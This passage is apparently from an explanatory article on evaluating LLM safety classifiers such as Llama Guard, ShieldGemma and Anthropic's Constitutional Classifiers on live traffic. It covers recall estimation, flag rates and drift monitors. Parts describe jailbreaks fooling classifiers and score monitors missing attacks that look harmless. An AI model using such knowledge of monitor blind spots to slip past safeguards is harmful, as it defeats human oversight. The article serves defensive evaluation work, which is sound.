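Leong then shortened the embeddings that the model compared, from thousands of numbers per item to 32. When the new items were public jailbreaks, the share of lists that included the correct label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But all the old items were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. The gains may be different for a more ordinary change in traffic.

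A model can perfectly separate two groups that don't differ. For one classifier, Leong split a set of harmless prompts into two groups at random. The model could still tell the groups apart with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but on other prompts its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. When each prompt has more numbers describing it than there are prompts, a model can nearly always find an accidental difference. Testers should therefore check the separation on items that the model hasn't seen.

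### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors call the effect of a changed mix a case-mix effect. A scan that finds large tumours more reliably than small ones will have higher recall in a cancer hospital than in a screening programme, where most tumours are still small. The false positive rate can also change, because patients with other illnesses may appear to have cancer.

Epic, which makes patient-record software, also sells a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals for *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of those stays.

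*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the threshold the hospital used, the model had a recall of 33%, a false positive rate of 17% and a precision of 12%, or about seven false alarms for every correct alert.

The base rate explains why a model with those error rates had such low precision. It can't explain the lower AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the patients or the definition of sepsis must have differed. There is some evidence for both.

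A later study, University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A likely reason is that very ill patients without sepsis resemble patients with it, much as an innocent question about malware resembles a request for malware.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, while his team defined its onset and timing differently. To separate the effect of the definition from that of differences in patients, somebody would have to score the same patients under both definitions, and then compare groups of similar patients between hospitals. The buyer of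 a safety classifier can make the same comparisons using the vendor's labels and its own.

### Two figures from live traffic

Anthropic has published measurements on real traffic of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. Adding a version trained to block chemical weapons information raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

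*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the paper, describes this rise as not statistically significant. Anthropic seems to have reached this conclusion by comparing the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. If the classifiers only added 19 refusals to those Claude made anyway, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, which excludes zero.

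The average also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. The earlier prototype that withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attacks refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so it would be misleading to combine its robustness with the later version's refusal rate.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the successor in shadow deployment, meaning they ran it on live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. It ran on queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of them. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage for further checking.

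In its blog post about the new system, Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the two figures measure different things:

| | 2025 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Refusals added to Claude's own | All queries the classifiers would block |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Sample | 5,000 at random | One month of traffic |
| Harms covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
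| Result | 0.38 points | 0.05% |

The paper also contains a fairer comparison. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design and report that it refused 0.073% of production queries, so 0.05% is a reduction of about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost more to run.

The thresholds also show how well public data predict live results. The researchers set their version of the older design and one of the intermediate designs to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On production traffic, they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. Tehabsim and colleagues' threshold carried over much less well, perhaps because they had set it on curated instructions instead of real conversations.

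### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. Some of those queries may have been harmful. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

flag rate = b·r + (1 − b)·f

Many combinations of these give the same flag rate. All of the following classifiers flag 500 exchanges in a million:

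| Harmful exchanges per million | Harmful ones flagged | Acceptable ones flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0.05% |

When harm is rare, the flag rate puts an upper limit on the false positive rate. Anthropic's wording therefore can't make false alarms look much rarer than they are, and may make them look more common. But recall can't be estimated from the flag rate, because a program that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would also have a flag rate of 0.05%.

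The evidence that the system catches attacks comes from people hired to attack it, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it can't show what share of the real misuse in Claude's traffic the system catches. Estimating that share requires looking for harmful exchanges among those the system let through.

### Estimating recall by score band

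Labelling a simple random sample of traffic would be very wasteful, because nearly every item would be acceptable. It is cheaper to sample more heavily where harm is more likely:

1. Record the classifier's score for every exchange over some period.
2. Divide the exchanges into bands by score, such as flagged, near the threshold, and the rest.
3. Draw a random sample from each band and have people label it without seeing the scores.
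4. Multiply the share of harmful items in each sample by the size of its band.
5. Divide the estimated number of harmful exchanges that the classifier flagged by the estimated number in all the bands.

For a million exchanges, the results might be:

| Band | Exchanges | Harmful share of the sample | Estimated harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Near the threshold | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
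| The rest | 989,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 |

The point estimate of recall is 800/1,000, or 80%. The labels also give a good estimate of the false positive rate. About 200 of the roughly 999,000 acceptable exchanges were flagged, or 0.02%, which is lower than the flag rate of 0.1%.

The recall estimate is much less certain. By the rule of three, finding no harmful items among the 2,000 sampled from the last band only shows that the true harmful share there is probably below 0.15%. A share of 0.15% would be about 1,480 of the band's 989,000 exchanges, which would raise the total number of harmful exchanges to about 2,480 and lower recall to about 32%.

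The middle band affects the recall estimate far less. If people labelled 1,000 of its exchanges and found 20 harmful, the 95% interval for the whole band would be about 130 to 310 harmful exchanges. This uncertainty alone would move estimated recall only between about 72% and 86%.

Each labelled item in the last band stands for about 495 exchanges. If the labellers had found one harmful exchange there, the estimate of recall would have fallen from 80% to 54%. Wrongly marking one acceptable exchange as harmful would have the same effect, so a second person should check every harmful label in this band. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because if the labellers don't recognise a disguised harmful request, they will mark it as acceptable and the estimate of recall will be too high.

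To rule out a recall below 70% in the same way, the tester would have to label about 20,700 exchanges in the last band and find no harm in any of them. A company that handles millions of exchanges might pay for that once a year. It could also divide the band further using other signals, such as users' reports, an account's history or the output of an unrelated classifier, which would help it find harmful exchanges that the classifier missed. But most of the traffic will still be in a band where nothing looks suspicious, and the company can show that this band contains almost no harm only by labeling many exchanges from it.

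### Adding machine labels to human ones

A language model can label far more exchanges than people can, but its labels contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human labels to correct the average of many machine labels:

estimate = average machine label for all items + average of (human label − machine label) for the items people checked

Suppose a judge model labels 100,000 exchanges and calls 5% of them harmful. People then label a random 1,000 of these and find 14 that the judge wrongly called harmful and 6 harmful ones that it missed. If a harmful label counts as 1 and an acceptable one as 0, the average correction is (6 − 14)/1,000, or −0.8 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful exchanges is 4.2%.

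The 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points. Without the judge, human labels on the same 1,000 exchanges would have given a margin of about 1.2 points. Adding the judge reduced the margin about as much as doubling the number of human labels would have.

How much the method helps depends on how often the judge agrees with people. A poor judge can make the margin of error wider than human labels alone would, although some versions of the method avoid this by giving an unreliable judge less weight. The estimate stays correct on average even if the judge is biased, as long as people check a random sample. If they check only the exchanges the judge flagged, they will never see what it missed, and the correction will be wrong.

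The method can't fix the recall estimate in the earlier example. Suppose the judge labels all 989,000 exchanges in the last band acceptable, and people agree about the 2,000 they check. The usual formula gives a margin of zero because the checked sample contains no disagreements, but the judge could have missed up to about 1,480 harmful exchanges. A judge is more useful in this band for choosing extra exchanges for people to read, especially if it works differently from the classifier and so makes different mistakes.

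To estimate recall, the tester divides the corrected estimate of the number of harmful exchanges the classifier flagged by the corrected estimate of the number of all harmful exchanges. The margin of error for this ratio has to account for the labels that the two estimates share. If none of the counts are close to zero, a simple way to calculate this margin is to resample the labelled exchanges many times within each band.

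### What confidential logs allow

All of this requires someone to read a few thousand real conversations. A company may be allowed to do that for some purposes but not others. For example, Anthropic measured refusals on real conversations, but Sharma and colleagues collected their harmless training examples from contractors rather than from production traffic.

The classifier and the judge can score the whole log automatically on the company's own machines, so that people read only the random sample. Once they have labelled an exchange, the company can delete the text and keep the label, the scores and the exchange's probability of being sampled. The company can use these to recalculate recall at another threshold, but it would need the text to correct a label or apply a new policy.

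If an outside auditor wants to check the result, the company can put the log in a secure enclave and let the auditor's program draw the sample there. Some approved people still have to read the sample.

Logs can also be incomplete, because some customers' contracts may forbid the company to store their conversations. The estimate doesn't cover those customers, who might include the hospitals and law firms whose messages differ most from everyone else's. Where the contracts permit it, the company can still count their messages and record the classifier's scores. If these scores are distributed very differently from those in the stored log, the company probably shouldn't apply the recall estimate to these customers.

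### Watching the scores after release

Between rounds of labelling, a developer can watch the classifier's scores for signs of change. Leong tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from a normal period. For each possible score, it calculates what share of each set of scores is at or below that score. The monitor raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, exceeds a limit.

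The experiment had 800 runs, with 20 random repetitions for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes. In each run, the monitor received 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. A run counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a separate stream of harmless prompts.

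The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the runs. With the smaller window, it needed about 40 new prompts on average to detect the change. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the harmless stream.

Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier. A service with a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so even at 2% it could expect around 40 false alarms a day unless it set a stricter limit.

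Ordinary variety in traffic can also raise a monitor's false alarm rate. Leong calibrated the monitor for one classifier on harmless prompts from a single source, then ran it on a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%, so developers should calibrate the monitor on traffic like their own.

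The change was also unusually easy to detect, because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts were of the new kind, they had to make up 20% of those prompts for the monitor to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. A different method, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect the change. On mixed harmless traffic, this method raised false alarms in every stream in one trial and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not resolve the conflict. If 0.01% of traffic is harmful, a hundredfold increase would bring it to only 1%, well below the share either method needed.

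### Watching for likely errors

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, monitors estimates of a classifier's mistakes instead of the classifier's scores. It reads the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct under the deployer's policy. It uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict is a miss and a wrong "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm. The system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. It also counts doubtful verdicts of each type and issues an alert if either type becomes more common.

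The researchers tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm that they had kept out of the probes' training data. Each run began with 2,000 ordinary items. They then mixed in items from one category, raising its share of the traffic steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They did ten runs for each category.

| Monitor | Changes detected | Median share of new items at first alarm | False alarms on unchanged streams |
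|---|---|---|---|
| Regime-Conditional Verification | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| KS statistic on the scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |

The new monitor typically raised its alarm after about 420 items from the new category had arrived. The KS monitor took roughly 1,200 more items of traffic to react, but it had no false alarms. The researchers had allowed both monitors a false alarm rate of up to 30% per stream, so the KS monitor might have been just as fast with a more sensitive limit. On this evidence, a developer who only wants an alarm has little reason to prefer the new monitor, which is more complicated. The 90 unchanged streams were variations on a single stream, so they are weaker evidence than 90 separate streams would be.

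A developer can also retrain the probes after an alarm without changing the classifier. In a separate set of 100 trials, the researchers labelled up to 1,200 items after each alarm to update the probes and another 300 to check the result. In 79 trials, the updated system came within 5 points of its original recall and false positive rate, using a median of 600 labels.

Many of these 79 systems probably didn't need the update. In 35 of them, it left recall the same or slightly lower, so the system had very likely met the standard already. The median gain in recall was only 1.4 points. The alarms had correctly detected new traffic, but in many cases that traffic had done little measurable harm to the system's performance.

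### What to do after an alarm

Detecting a shift in scores does not measure a loss of accuracy. Leong's mixed traffic set off alarms even though every prompt in it was supposed to be harmless. Score monitoring can also miss real attacks. When Leong streamed 22 attacks that had fooled one of the classifiers, the monitor on that classifier's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the attacks now scored like harmless prompts. The number of blocked requests is no better as a warning because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful requests that get through don't change it.

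An alarm is therefore a reason to label a new sample by score band and compare it with the last one. The developer needs about 200 harmful items from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. One of Sandoval and Topcu's 300-item checks contained only 47 harmful items, so each one changed the measured recall by more than 2 points.

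A successful attack may never trigger an alert, so the developer should also label samples on a schedule. With quarterly samples, the developer could keep plotting performance over time, as TESSERACT does for malware detectors, but using real traffic instead of a timestamped test set.

Rerunning the original test set with each check on live traffic helps explain a drop in recall, as long as the developers who tune the classifier get no feedback from it. If recall falls only on live traffic, the traffic or the labelling has probably changed. If it also falls on the original test set, the classifier itself has probably changed, perhaps because somebody updated the language model that a probe reads.
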